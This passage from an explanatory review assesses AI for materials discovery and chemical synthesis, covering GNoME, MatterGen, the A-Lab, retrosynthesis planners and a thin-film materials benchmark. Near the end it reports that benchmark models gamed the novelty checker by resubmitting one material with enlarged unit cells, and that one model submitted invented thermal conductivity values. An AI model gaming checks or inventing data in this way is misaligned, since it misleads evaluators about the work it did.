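per shared site, where T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The expression is always negative, so mixing lowers the free energy. For an equal mixture at 1,000 °C it comes to −76 meV per site. Full order therefore beats random mixing at that temperature only if keeping the two elements apart saves more than 76 meV per site. With two metals of nearly the same size and charge, it usually saves much less.

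Real crystals also have defects, such as missing atoms. Dale and colleagues point out that models of ideal crystals omit disorder and defects, which can determine whether a phase forms.

The hull also doesn't show how fast atoms move or what a chemist has to start from. It gives the state that the atoms would reach with unlimited time. In a furnace, two of the starting powders may quickly form a by-product that then hardly reacts with the third. *Beyond Structure* (Lambard, 2026) lists other obstacles: the ingredients may be unavailable or toxic, the reaction may need extreme pressure, and a recipe that works for a few milligrams may fail on a larger scale.

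Materials above the hull can sometimes still be made. Liu, Anjah and colleagues (2026) note in *Generative and multimodal AI for materials prediction and design* that many useful materials are metastable, meaning they would have less energy in some other form but do not readily change into it. For example, some steels get their combination of strength and ductility from controlled heating and working, and manufacturers can make amorphous silicon by depositing it from a vapour. Liu and colleagues still consider distance from the hull a useful first check, because crystals far above it are unlikely to form.

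### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

Merchant and colleagues offered two kinds of evidence that their crystals were realistic. The first came from recalculating stability with r²SCAN, a more accurate version of DFT. Of the new compounds with two or three elements, 84% were still stable, as were 86.8% of the four-element compounds the team tested. The comparable figure for the Materials Project was 90%. *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* (2026), a later analysis of the GNoME data, notes that the disagreements between the two methods concentrate near the hull, and that older databases have the same problem. A prediction that a crystal is stable is thus much weaker when the margin is a few meV per atom than when it is a hundred.

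The other evidence came from experiments. GNoME used databases from March 2021, and laboratories kept making crystals while the search ran. The team found 736 matches between its structures and crystals that other people had made independently. Of the 3,182 compositions that the Materials Project had added since the snapshot, GNoME's database contained 2,202 (69%), and 91% of those matched on structure. So the search finds many of the crystals that other researchers arrive at by other means. It is much harder to estimate what share of the 381,000 could exist, because the matches give no evidence about the rest.

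In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the experimental chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) asked whether the entries on the list were credible, novel and useful, and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were all three. They looked at 250 entries in a public subset and ten more chosen at random from the full list, and compared the symmetries of all 384,870 entries with those of known crystals.

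Their main objection concerns disorder. One entry, TbSmSeO₂, puts terbium and samarium on separate sites. The two metals have the same charge and almost the same size (0.92 and 0.96 Å), so in a real sample they would almost certainly mix. The mixed crystal would have the same structure as a known compound, La₂SeO₂. Another entry, TbHo₂Tm₉Co₄, contains three rare-earth metals that are nearly interchangeable. Treating the three as one metal gives the formula of a family of compounds that chemists have already made with most of the rare earths.

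The symmetry comparison suggests that such cases are common. When a calculation gives two similar metals separate sites, the crystal loses some of its symmetry, often including its centre of symmetry, the point through which every atom has an identical partner on the opposite side. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list, which account for about 34% of its entries, all lack such a centre. Among the 24 most common types in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main collection of known inorganic crystals, only one lacks a centre, and it accounts for about 1% of entries. The comparison is better evidence than any single odd formula because it covers the whole list.

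Nearly 42,000 entries, or 11% of the list, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which makes most of them useless as materials. One entry, TbSmF₃₀, has so much fluorine that the predicted crystal contains loose fluorine molecules. Cheetham and Seshadri suspect that entries like this appear because the energy of a gas is hard to calculate.

Cheetham and Seshadri found a known crystal with the same basic structure for each of the ten randomly chosen entries. Ten is a small sample, and a known structure with different elements in it is still a new compound that may be useful. They were impressed by one of the ten, Ga₂Nb₂₀Os₈, which belongs to a known family of complicated metallic structures.

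A larger comparison found much the same pattern. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) checked 5,000 publicly released GNoME crystals against 81,531 formulas that the ICSD has added for the period since 1980. Only 3.6% of the GNoME crystals had a combination of elements found anywhere in the experimental record, but 76.8% had a familiar ratio of atoms, such as one to one to one. The 5,000 are a curated selection, so the full list may be less novel. The low 3.6% figure also overstates how much new chemistry there is, because adding a third interchangeable rare earth to a known compound counts as a new combination.

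*Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) shows that GNoME disproportionately predicts mixtures of metals. It used a machine-learned model to pick out GNoME crystals that chemists could probably make. Of the four-element crystals the model picked, 81% contained three or more metals, compared with 23% of the four-element crystals that laboratories have made. The more metals a crystal has, the more likely two of them are to swap places.

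The same study looked for GNoME structures that laboratories have made since 2023 and found 17 among recent additions to the ICSD. These 17 and the original 736 don't show that anyone made a material because GNoME had proposed it. The most direct test of such predictions is the 2026 experiment by Di Gianluca and colleagues, in which eight of 34 attempts produced an ordered compound of the intended composition. GNoME's practical value may lie in screening. Merchant and colleagues found 528 promising lithium conductors in GNoME's list, 25 times as many as an earlier search, but these are also predictions.

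### MatterGen and its test compound

In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft introduced MatterGen, which generates crystals from scratch by diffusion, the method AlphaFold 3 uses for molecules. The developers took 607,683 known crystals, hid the identities of the atoms, scrambled their positions and distorted the repeating cell, then trained the network to reverse these changes. They can then fine-tune it on crystals with calculated properties so that a user can ask for, say, a particular stiffness. In one comparison limited to 180 DFT calculations, MatterGen produced 106 new candidates with a calculated stiffness above an extreme threshold, while screening a list of existing candidates produced 40.

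MatterGen's definition of "stable" is looser than GNoME's. Zeni and colleagues count a crystal as stable if it is less than 100 meV per atom above the hull, so the imaginary A₃B, at 30 meV, would pass. Of 1,024 generated crystals, 75% met this standard against the team's largest reference set, but only 3% were below the hull. The looser standard is defensible, since the battery compound Na₂LiYCl₆ seems to have formed at 15 meV above the hull. However, the 75% cannot be compared with GNoME's 80% because the definitions differ.

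For a laboratory test, the team generated 8,192 candidate crystals for each of four target values of the bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists compression. Automatic filters left 75. Experts picked four of those, and the laboratory managed to make one, TaCr₂O₆, although its tantalum and chromium atoms were mixed rather than on separate sites as predicted.

The target bulk modulus was 200 gigapascals (GPa), and DFT predicted 222 for the ordered crystal. The team pressed a fine tip into the sample, measured its stiffness, and used a calculated constant to convert that into a bulk modulus. Four measurements gave an average of 158 GPa and a maximum of 169. Zeni and colleagues report a result within 20% of the target. That holds for the maximum, but the average is 21% below the target. They prefer the maximum because the powder sample probably contained gaps that made it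 softer.

The dispute is about whether TaCr₂O₆ was new. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that MatterGen had predicted a compound from its own training data. More generally, Juelsholt says that prediction tools handle crystal sites shared by different elements badly, and so mistake known disordered compounds for new ordered ones. The connection can be hard to see from the formula, because when tantalum and chromium share sites, a chemist would write the same material as Ta₁/₃Cr₂/₃O₂, which looks like a simple dioxide of mixed metals.

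Zeni and colleagues had anticipated this kind of mistake. They checked novelty against 850,384 ordered crystals and 117,652 disordered ones, using a program they wrote to match the two kinds. If Juelsholt is right, the check failed on the one compound the team made. Liu and colleagues cite the case as an example of how much a claim of novelty depends on how researchers represent disorder and what they compare against.

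If the compound was already known, it would still be weak evidence, from one sample, about whether MatterGen can hit a target stiffness, but not about whether the model can find new materials. Zeni and colleagues have a better argument that it can, because MatterGen generated more than 2,000 experimentally confirmed crystals that were not in its training data. This shows that some of its proposals can be made, but it does not give a success rate, because nobody has tried to make the others.

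### What the A-Lab made

The A-Lab in Berkeley was an attempt to make new materials faster. Its original paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describes robots that handle solid powders, which often need milling before they react properly. Software proposed recipes using patterns learned from published syntheses, and other software interpreted the X-ray data. When a recipe failed, the system used the result to choose another. According to Berkeley Lab, the researchers tested the laboratory using some of GNoME's calculations alongside the Materials Project. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review of automated laboratories, gives the original result as 41 new compounds from 58 oxide and phosphate targets in 17 days.

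The first of critics' two objections was that the X-ray data did not clearly identify the products. X-ray diffraction is poor at telling apart metals with similar numbers of electrons, so an ordered crystal and its disordered version can give nearly the same pattern. Szymanski and colleagues went through the patterns by hand and, in their correction, upheld the software's conclusion for 36 of 40 compounds and called the other four inconclusive. They also dropped a compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because the software's training data had included it by mistake. The amended result is 36 of 57 targets, as Xu and colleagues report, or 63% instead of 71%. Reviewers examined the new analysis, but the team was checking its own claim.

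The second objection was that the compounds were not new, which the team largely conceded. Disorder was again part of the problem. Cheetham and Seshadri note that a commentary on the A-Lab had pointed to the same suspicious symmetries that they found in GNoME.

The remaining result is about making materials. For each of the 36 compounds, the software had to find a recipe without having the compound in its training data, and the robots then carried it out. This is useful and a fair test of synthesis planning for oxides and phosphates, but it is not evidence that AI can find new materials. The 63% success rate may not carry over to compounds that nobody has ever made, some of which may be impossible to make.

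### What a stability benchmark measures

*A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presents Matbench Discovery, a public benchmark for the learned models used in such searches. It tests them as they would be used in practice, to choose which crystals to check with a DFT calculation. The main score, F1, uses the same formula as CASP's score for complexes, but for stable crystals instead of contacts. A second score, the discovery acceleration factor, measures how many times more likely the model's picks are to be stable than random picks. If 10% of the crystals in the test set were stable and 50% of the model's picks were, the factor would be 5.

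In early results on Materials Project's *Matbench Discovery* page, the three best models had an F1 of about 0.6 and acceleration factors of up to 5. All three were interatomic potentials, which learn the forces on atoms as well as the energy of a crystal. The results also showed that a model with a small average error can still put many crystals on the wrong side of the hull, because most crystals in the test set lie close to it.

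As scores on this benchmark rise, researchers waste less computing time on unstable crystals and can search more widely. But the benchmark's correct answers come from DFT, so a model with a perfect F1 would reproduce DFT's mistakes, including those that r²SCAN corrects, and would still treat every crystal as ordered and at absolute zero. A better model also would not have ruled out the compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues failed to make, because DFT had already listed those as stable or nearly so. Models could reach the maximum score without any change in the share of predicted materials that a laboratory can make.

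### Is there a protein databank for materials?

AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), which covered about 100,000 different proteins when the model came out. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD) has about 200,000 entries, so a lack of known structures doesn't quite explain the slower progress in materials, although it is a common explanation. Structures are also less informative for materials than for proteins. For many proteins, the sequence is enough to determine the shape, and the shape explains much of what the protein does. A material's formula does not determine its structure, since the same atoms can form several crystals or none, and the crystal structure often does not determine how the material performs.

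Van, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of AI for Materials Science*, explain that a material's properties come from its structure at many scales, from electrons up to objects large enough to hold. A metal part, for example, consists of small crystal grains, and whether it cracks depends on the boundaries between the grains as well as the arrangement of atoms inside them. Labelled data on these structures and properties are scarce and expensive to produce. Liu and colleagues add that a material's properties also depend on how it was processed. Two samples with the same composition and crystal structure can differ in toughness because one was cooled faster. A materials databank would therefore have to record how each sample was processed, what it looked like at several magnifications and how it behaved in tests.

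Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, conclude that more data alone will not solve the problem, because data are too scarce and synthesis too complicated, and that AI needs to be combined with chemical insight. Lambard draws a different lesson, which is that researchers have been modelling the wrong thing. Most models start from a structure and predict its properties, leaving somebody else to work out how to make it. Lambard proposes to start from the procedure instead:

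P → X → y,

where P is a complete recipe (ingredients, order of operations, temperatures, times), X is the structure that results, and y is the properties. A model of this kind would search for a recipe that gives the desired properties. Since every candidate is already a procedure, the question of how to make it no longer comes at the end.

Lambard says that laboratories have made fewer than 2% of more than 50,000 low-energy materials from computational surveys, and takes this as evidence that the current approach is failing. Nobody has tried to make most of these materials, so the figure is weaker evidence of failure than it seems. It does show that researchers have predicted far more materials than laboratories can test.

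The obvious objection to Lambard's proposal is that data on procedures is even harder to get than data on structures. Lambard replies that automated laboratories and software that extracts recipes from papers are quickly producing such data. But papers leave gaps in their recipes and seldom report failures, and a model trained only on recipes that worked has little information about which ones will fail. Models that predict synthesizability directly also lack examples of failure, because nobody can prove that a material is impossible to make, and a compound may be missing from the record because it never interested anyone.

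Lambard describes other difficulties. Going from P to X is often harder than going from a structure to its properties, because the result depends on the path the reaction takes and even on the vessel. Identifying what a recipe has produced is often the slowest step. Software can already tune temperatures and times for a known recipe, but inventing a whole procedure for a new inorganic material is at an early stage. Route planners for organic molecules are more mature but only partly apply to inorganic materials.

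Washington University in St. Louis reported in August 2026 that Zhiling Zheng's group had trained language models on about 4,000 published modifications to the organic parts of metal–organic frameworks, which are porous crystals built from metal ions and organic linkers. The group used the models to find ten candidates that simulations predicted would collect water from air better than the best aluminium-based frameworks, but it has not yet been shown that these candidates can be made. The A-Lab's 36 compounds are stronger support for learning from procedures, because its software drew on published recipes to propose its own, which robots then tested.

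## How well can AI plan and predict chemical synthesis?

Most drugs, dyes and fragrances are organic molecules, which have a framework of carbon atoms. Organic syntheses are easier to plan than inorganic ones because many organic reactions work in much the same way on different molecules. A chemist can often work out on paper how to make a molecule nobody has made before. AI has become good at this planning, but it is much less reliable at predicting how well a planned reaction will work or which conditions it needs.

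Retrosynthesis means planning backwards from a target molecule to purchasable starting materials. For example, the simple molecule 3-phenylpyridine has two six-sided rings joined by a single bond, one ring made entirely of carbon and the other containing a nitrogen atom. The obvious idea is to cut the bond between the rings. A standard reaction called Suzuki coupling forms such bonds by using a palladium catalyst to join a ring that carries bromine to a ring that carries a boron group. Suppliers sell both pieces, so the route has one step.

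The chemist also wants to know the yield, which is the amount of product as a percentage of the most that the starting materials could give. Side reactions lower the yield. For example, the boron group can fall off before the rings join, or two identical rings can join to each other. Low yields matter more in longer routes because the yields of the steps multiply. Ten steps at 80% each leave 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the possible product.

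Finally, the chemist has to choose conditions: a palladium compound, a ligand (a molecule that attaches to the palladium and changes its behaviour), a base, a solvent, a temperature and a time. Ten options for each of the first four already make 10,000 combinations. The same two rings may couple well under some of them and hardly at all under others.

### How a route planner works

A typical route planner combines a model that proposes single backward steps, or disconnections, with a search that chains them together. Many of these models use templates, which are rules that record which bonds change in a known type of reaction. Run backwards, the template for a Suzuki coupling breaks a bond between two rings and puts a bromine on one ring and a boron group on the other. Software extracts thousands of templates from recorded reactions, and a neural network learns to estimate which ones suit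 a given target. Other models work without templates and generate the starting materials directly, writing each molecule as a string of characters.

If the proposed starting materials are not for sale, the planner treats them as new targets and repeats the process. The possibilities multiply quickly. With fifty disconnections for each molecule, a sequence of ten steps could go about 10¹⁷ ways. Planners therefore need a way to decide which branches deserve more attention, and a common choice is Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in programs that play Go. At each molecule, the search picks the disconnection with the highest value of a formula such as

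W/N + c × P × √T / (1 + N),

where N is how often the search has already tried that disconnection, W/N is the average success of those tries, P is the network's initial estimate that the disconnection is a good one, T is the total number of tries at this molecule, and c sets how adventurous the search is. Suppose the network gives disconnection A a P of 0.6 and disconnection B a P of 0.3, and the search has tried A nine times with an average success of 0.2. With c = 1, A scores 0.2 + 0.6 × 3/10 = 0.38. B, still untried, scores 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so the search turns to B.

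The planner counts a target as solved when every branch of the route ends in a molecule from a supplier's catalogue. A computer can check this instantly, but passing the check does not show that the route would work. *Solvent* (2026), which introduces a planner based on a language model, lists other factors that determine the outcome in a laboratory: the reaction conditions, whether each reaction happens at the right place and with the right handedness, competing reactions, the stability of the intermediate molecules, purification, reproducibility and scale.

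### What top-k accuracy measures

Researchers usually test the single-step model separately, on reactions from patents. They show it a product and check whether the patent's starting materials are among its first k suggestions. Top-k accuracy is the share of products for which they are, so top-1 accuracy counts only the first suggestion. The standard dataset, USPTO-50K, contains 50,016 reactions of ten broad classes, taken from US patents. According to *Single-step Retrosynthesis via Reinforcement Learning from Forward Feedback* (2026), the usual split sets aside 5,007 of them for the final test.

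A patent records one way to make a molecule, but there may be several. For 3-phenylpyridine, the bromine could sensibly be on the nitrogen-containing ring and the boron group on the other, or the reverse. If the patent used one and the model ranks the other first, the model gets no credit at top-1. Even when the model's answer matches the patent, the starting materials may be hard to obtain, and the score doesn't cover reaction conditions.

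An alternative is round-trip accuracy. *Order Matters in Retrosynthesis* (2026) explains that a second model predicts what the suggested starting materials would produce, and the suggestion counts as correct if the prediction matches the target. This gives credit for sensible alternatives. But the second model has usually learned from the same kind of patent records as the first, so both can make the same mistakes.

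The most informative recent results come from *Reaction precedents extend retrosynthetic prediction beyond training coverage* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The team gathered 2.7 million patent reactions from before 2025 and tested models on USPTO-50K, on other reactions from 2001–2024, and on reactions from 2025. Some models also received five precedents, which are recorded reactions whose products resemble the target. RetroStepLM-RAG is the team's own small language model, trained on the 2.7 million reactions. The table gives top-1 accuracy.

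| Model | USPTO-50K | 2001–2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B alone | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B with precedents | 36.9% | 36.1% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash alone | 42.9% | 27.5% | 22.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash with precedents | 70.8% | 69.3% | 35.7% |
| RetroStepLM-RAG with precedents | 72.8% | 72.4% | 39.4% |

With precedents, Gemini, a general-purpose model from Google, beat all eight earlier specialised models that the team tested. Much of its success therefore came from looking up similar reactions, as a chemist would. But the precedents have to be relevant. When the team left only precedents of a different reaction type from the recorded answer, Gemini's accuracy on the 2025 reactions fell to 19.4%, lower than with no precedents.

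Sun and colleagues also measured how much the models depend on having seen a type of reaction before. They removed about half of the test reactions' templates from both the training data and the collection of precedents. On the removed types, the model's accuracy was 13.0% for 2001–2024 and 4.9% for 2025. When they restored the missing precedents without retraining the model, accuracy rose to 58.0% and 23.1%. A lack of examples was therefore a large part of the problem, and adding records to a database takes far fewer resources than training a new model.

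The model was also less accurate on the 2025 patents for reaction types it had trained on, scoring 69.9% on the older reactions and 38.2% on the new ones, so missing reaction types do not explain the whole drop. The newer molecules may be less like those in the training data, and the two test sets may differ in other ways, since the team sampled them differently. Scores of around 70% on the old benchmark overstate how often these models will match the reactions chemists go on to use.

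### From hand-written rules to language models

Chemists have tried to automate retrosynthesis since the 1960s. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation*, a review, traces the field to a 1969 program by Elias Corey and Todd Wipke that applied hand-written reaction rules. Neural networks took over much of this work in 2017 and 2018. The best-known early planner, from Marwin Segler, Mark Waller and colleagues, learned from 12.4 million reactions and used the kind of tree search described above. It was 30 times faster than a conventional search based on extracted rules and hand-designed heuristics, according to *Machine Learning in Unmanned Systems for Chemical Synthesis*.

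By 2026, planners could solve most targets in the usual benchmarks. With the larger of two search budgets, Sun and colleagues' models found complete routes for 84% to 97% of targets, depending on the benchmark and the search program. One benchmark consisted of molecules from 2025 patents whose recorded routes had 7 to 13 steps. These solve rates are far higher than the same models' top-1 accuracy on 2025 reactions because a planner needs only one complete route, which does not have to match the one in the patent. The model with the better top-1 accuracy did not always solve more targets.

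*Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (Armstrong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the patent benchmarks are saturated and no longer test what matters. Patents mostly contain routine reactions, and the planners were trained on the same patents. The team instead used 1,098 natural products, which are molecules made by living things that often have several fused rings and a precise three-dimensional shape. AiZynthFinder, a widely used template-based planner, solved only 13.8% of them when given up to 30 minutes for each. It solved 80% of a simpler subset under the same limits, so its failures on complex molecules probably come from missing templates rather than too little searching.

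The team's own system, SynthEx, solved 63.9%. In SynthEx, a language model proposes several overall strategies for a target, each built around one important reaction. It then writes out the steps as changes to individual atoms and bonds, checks them and repairs those that look unworkable. AiZynthFinder completes any remaining simple pieces. Without AiZynthFinder, SynthEx solved 25.0%.

The two solve rates are not directly comparable. AiZynthFinder can use only reactions that resemble recorded ones, whereas SynthEx can propose any change to a molecule, even one that no reaction could produce, so it could easily "solve" every target. The quality of the steps therefore matters more than the solve rate. Armstrong and colleagues asked ten synthetic chemists to rate 148 key steps without knowing which came from SynthEx and which from published syntheses. The chemists found no clear difference in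 feasibility, elegance or overall quality, but rated SynthEx's steps slightly lower for strategic value.

This is good evidence that a language model can propose steps that experts take seriously. But the team kept only the 47 of 70 targets for which SynthEx's strategy resembled the published one, which leaves out cases where its overall plan was different and perhaps worse. The chemists also judged the steps on paper, without testing them in the lab.

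A language model can also direct the search. In *Synthelite* (2025), it drafts a complete route, and a tree search then looks for known reactions that resemble each step. *Rachel* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) leaves every decision about the route to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The software carries out each proposed disconnection, checks that all the atoms are accounted for and that the reaction suits the rest of the molecule, and returns any warnings so that the model can revise its plan. GPT-5.5 found complete routes for 111 of 120 targets in a patent benchmark with the software, and for 95 without it. When fixed rules made the decisions instead of the model, the software found complete routes for at most 15.

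On a separate set of 25 difficult targets, mostly from studies that appeared after GPT-5.5's reported knowledge cutoff, the planner completed 24. Li and colleagues checked the steps with two models that predict the product of a reaction. For 58 of the patent targets, both models ranked the intended product among their ten most likely for 57.4% of the planner's steps, compared with 71.7% of the steps in the patents' own routes. Many steps that chemists have reported therefore fail this check, but the planner's steps still look less reliable. For the difficult targets, the figure was 21.8%. That could mean that many of the steps would fail in the lab, or that the two models were trained on too little unusual chemistry to assess them.

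### Why yields and conditions are harder to predict

Beker, Roszak and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*, found that none of their models meaningfully predicted the best conditions for Suzuki coupling, even when the models had to choose only a solvent and a base. They trained models ranging from simple neural networks to the most advanced kinds then available, using more than 10,000 examples involving rings like the nitrogen-containing one in 3-phenylpyridine. Suzuki coupling should be a favourable case for predicting conditions because it is one of the most popular reactions in drug research and chemists have published many examples.

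The likely reason, as the study's title suggests, is that the models learned which conditions are popular. If 70% of published couplings used the same base, a model that always named that base would agree with the literature 70% of the time without having learned anything about the molecules. Chemists choose a base partly because it worked for someone else or because they already have it in the lab, so the conditions they publish may not be the ones that would have worked best. Papers also seldom report how the same two molecules reacted under other conditions, and a model needs that comparison to learn which conditions are better.

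Yield data have a similar problem. *What can reaction databases teach us about Buchwald–Hartwig cross-couplings?* examined a related reaction, which joins a ring to a nitrogen atom. Chemists record at least 5,000 new examples of it a year. The recorded yields were skewed towards high values, possibly because chemists kept improving reactions that had first given low yields. Like published recipes for inorganic materials, these records include few failures, so a model trained on them will tend to overestimate the yields of new reactions.

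The records are also inconsistent. The same study found that median yields in patents were 20–30% lower than in other publications until 2014, after which the gap almost disappeared. Patents and papers serve different purposes, and a chemist who needs a few milligrams of a compound for a biological test has little reason to improve the yield. A low yield may therefore reflect a lack of effort rather than a difficult reaction. Chemists also measure yields in different ways. Some weigh the purified product, while others use an instrument to estimate the amount in the crude mixture, before any is lost in purification.

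These flaws do much less harm to retrosynthesis. Every successful reaction in a patent is a usable example of a disconnection, whether its yield was 30% or 90%. A model can learn that chemists join two rings by Suzuki coupling without seeing a coupling fail. To predict yields, it has to learn how the couplings that work differ from those that don't, and the published record contains too little information about that. This lack of data probably explains more of the gap than differences in model quality do, since Beker and colleagues tried many kinds of model on the same data and got the same result.

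Systematic experiments avoid much of this bias. In high-throughput experimentation, a laboratory runs many small reactions side by side and records every result, including reactions that yield no product. Testing twenty pairs of molecules with every combination of eight ligands and six bases, for example, would take 960 reactions. Such data can also help explain how a reaction works. Franklin, Donaldson, Firth and colleagues (2026) did this for one coupling of interest to drug makers in *Extracting Mechanistic Information from an Open Data Set*, and they note that laboratories increasingly deposit data of this kind in public databases. But the coverage of these datasets is limited, so a model can learn one very well and still fail on a molecule that was not in it.

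Later in 2022, all seven researchers from the Suzuki study took part in a project that generated its own data. In *Closed-loop optimization of general reaction conditions for heteroaryl Suzuki-Miyaura coupling* (Angello, Rathore and colleagues, 2022), software chose which reactions to try, a robot ran them, and the results guided the next choice. The aim was to find one set of conditions that would work reasonably well for many different pairs of rings. Chemistry World's *All Suzuki–Miyaura articles* page describes the outcome as the best general conditions yet, with yields doubled. Much the same team had failed with thousands of published examples but succeeded with experiments designed for the purpose. However, the new goal was also easier, since it required good conditions for a whole class of reactions rather than the best ones for each pair.

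### AI-planned syntheses in the laboratory

Early laboratory tests relied on people to supply details that the software could not predict. In 2019, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) combined a route planner with a robotic system that ran the reactions. MIT News reported that expert chemists first reviewed each route and refined it into a recipe. A later review, *Integrating Computational and Experimental Workflows for Accelerated Organic Materials Discovery*, says that specific, workable reaction conditions are difficult to predict without human intuition.

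MOSAIC, a system from Yale University, is designed to write laboratory procedures for chemical reactions. *Collective Intelligence of Specialized Language Models Guides Realization of de novo Chemical Synthesis* (2025) describes how the team sorted millions of published procedures into 2,489 groups of similar reactions and trained a copy of a small open language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each group. When a chemist specifies a reaction, the model for the nearest group writes the procedure. The team used these procedures to make more than 35 new compounds in the laboratory, including potential drugs, agrochemicals and cosmetic ingredients. The reactions included Suzuki and Buchwald–Hartwig couplings.

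*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, gives MOSAIC's success rate as 71%. If that is the share of attempted compounds that the team made, it attempted about 50. Gaulin writes in *Yale Launches AI Platform That Generates Experimental Chemistry Protocols* that MOSAIC writes laboratory procedures for compounds that chemists want to make, so people rather than the AI chose the targets. The success rate could be higher or lower for targets that other people picked.

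MOSAIC's success can be consistent with the Suzuki study's results, even though MOSAIC also learned from published reactions. Beker and colleagues asked for the best conditions, while a chemist who needs a small sample of a new compound can accept any conditions that give enough of it. Popular conditions are often popular because they work on many molecules, so a model that has learned little more than what chemists usually do could still help them make new compounds, even if it is poor at finding the conditions with the highest yield.

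In June 2026, OpenAI and Molecule.one, a chemistry company, reported a test in which AI had more control over what to study. They connected GPT-5.4 to Maria, Molecule.one's chemistry system, and to an automated laboratory that runs microlitre-scale reactions. R&D World reported that the combined system improved a version of the Chan–Lam coupling, which medicinal chemists use to attach nitrogen to a ring but have struggled to run reliably. Chemists then repeated representative reactions by hand on a larger scale to confirm the results. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* says that the AI picked the research area, generated and rated the proposals, and ran the experiments. This is the companies' own account of their products. The result also concerns conditions for one type of reaction, so it is little evidence of whether AI can plan a long synthesis.

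Planners have improved most on long syntheses, which also have the least laboratory evidence. Li and colleagues state that a complete route in their test is not a laboratory synthesis, and Armstrong and colleagues call feasibility in the laboratory the field's next frontier. The routes to Li and colleagues' difficult targets average about 13 steps. If each step had a 95% chance of working, independently of the others, a whole route would work only about half the time (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51). At 80% per step, it would work about one time in eighteen. Chemists rarely give up after one failure, though. They change the solvent, protect a sensitive part of the molecule or find a way around the failed step. A fair test would therefore record how many changes each route needed as well as whether the chemists made the target. People outside the project would choose the targets, as they do in CASP.

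## Can general-purpose AI models do laboratory science?

General-purpose models, which already do much of the reading, planning and coding around experiments, also do well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. In October 2025, Anthropic said Claude for Life Sciences had scored 0.83 on a set of questions about laboratory protocols, compared with 0.79 for people (Buntz, 2025, *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences with human-level performance at some tasks*). Such scores are weak evidence of what will happen when someone follows a model's instructions with real chemicals or cells.

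### Five hundred materials and one plausible recipe

*Material Discovery Bench*, which the start-up Discovered Materials released in August 2026, tests whether models can find a new material for computer chips and then explain how to make it. Stacking memory directly on top of logic would save a lot of energy by shortening the distance data travels, but the stack would overheat because the insulating layers in a chip conduct heat poorly. The models therefore look for an electrical insulator that conducts heat well.

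A candidate must have a thermal conductivity above 20 watts per metre per kelvin (silicon dioxide, a common insulator in chips, has about 1.4) and a dielectric constant, which measures how strongly it responds to an electric field, below 10. Its Young's modulus, or stiffness under stretching, must be at least 20 GPa, and its shear modulus at least 6 GPa. It must also be dynamically stable, meaning that if its atoms move slightly out of place, the forces between them push them back. All of these properties are assessed by simulation. Dynamic stability is a weaker condition than lying on the convex hull. Diamond is dynamically stable even though graphite is the lower-energy form of carbon.

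All seven models the company tested found materials that passed. Together, the models produced more than 500 candidates that the company describes as previously unknown. A single run used 30 to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes).

The models also had to write a recipe for depositing each material as a thin film. Specialists in film deposition wrote the grading criteria, a language model applied them, and the specialists reviewed and calibrated its grading. The company gives a full breakdown of the verdicts for four models.

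| Model | Materials found per run | Would not attempt | Could attempt, unlikely to succeed | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 65 | 14 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.4 | 214 | 10 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.0 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.7 | 143 | 20 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna found between 1.3 and 3.0 materials per run and also wrote no plausible recipes. (For Opus 5 and Fable 5, the verdicts add up to two or three more than the number of submissions the company lists, but this doesn't change the result.) The grader rejected about nine in ten of these recipes outright, some of them as dangerous, most commonly because the recipe gave no reasonable way for the intended crystal to form. The chemists in the battery project had the same problem when three of their four chlorides turned into a known compound.

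The poor verdicts could mean that the models know too little about making films, or that they picked materials nobody could make. The models do have some knowledge of how to make known materials. *Language Models Enable Data-Augmented Inorganic Materials Synthesis Planning* (2025) tested older general-purpose models, including GPT-4.1, on 1,000 recorded reactions. At best, a model's first suggestion of starting compounds was correct in 53.8% of cases, and one of its first five was correct in 66.8%. But the study describes this as recalling conditions from the scientific literature, which isn't possible for a new material. Asking film specialists to write recipes for the same 500 materials would help distinguish between the two explanations. If the specialists also failed, the main problem would be the choice of materials.

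The count of 500 also deserves some caution. On one earlier run, Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times, describing it with larger and larger repeating cells that the novelty-checking software counted as different crystals. Opus 5 did the same thing ten times on another run. A laboratory that tried to make Fable 5's 58 duplicates would have quickly found that they were one substance. Fable 5 also made 15 submissions in a row with an invented thermal conductivity, although it had been instructed to submit measured values and told that the grader would recompute them. Honest entries can also be very similar. One series from Fable 5 consisted of diamond-like films of carbon and hydrogen that differed mainly in their number of layers.

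Discovered Materials also stands to gain from showing that ordinary models can do simulation but not synthesis or testing. It builds AI agents that work across all three, according to Business Standard's *AI materials startup Discovered Materials raises $9 million seed round*. The benchmark covers one narrow class of material, and thin films are hard to make. The tested models predate the GPT-6 models that OpenAI used to design proteins.

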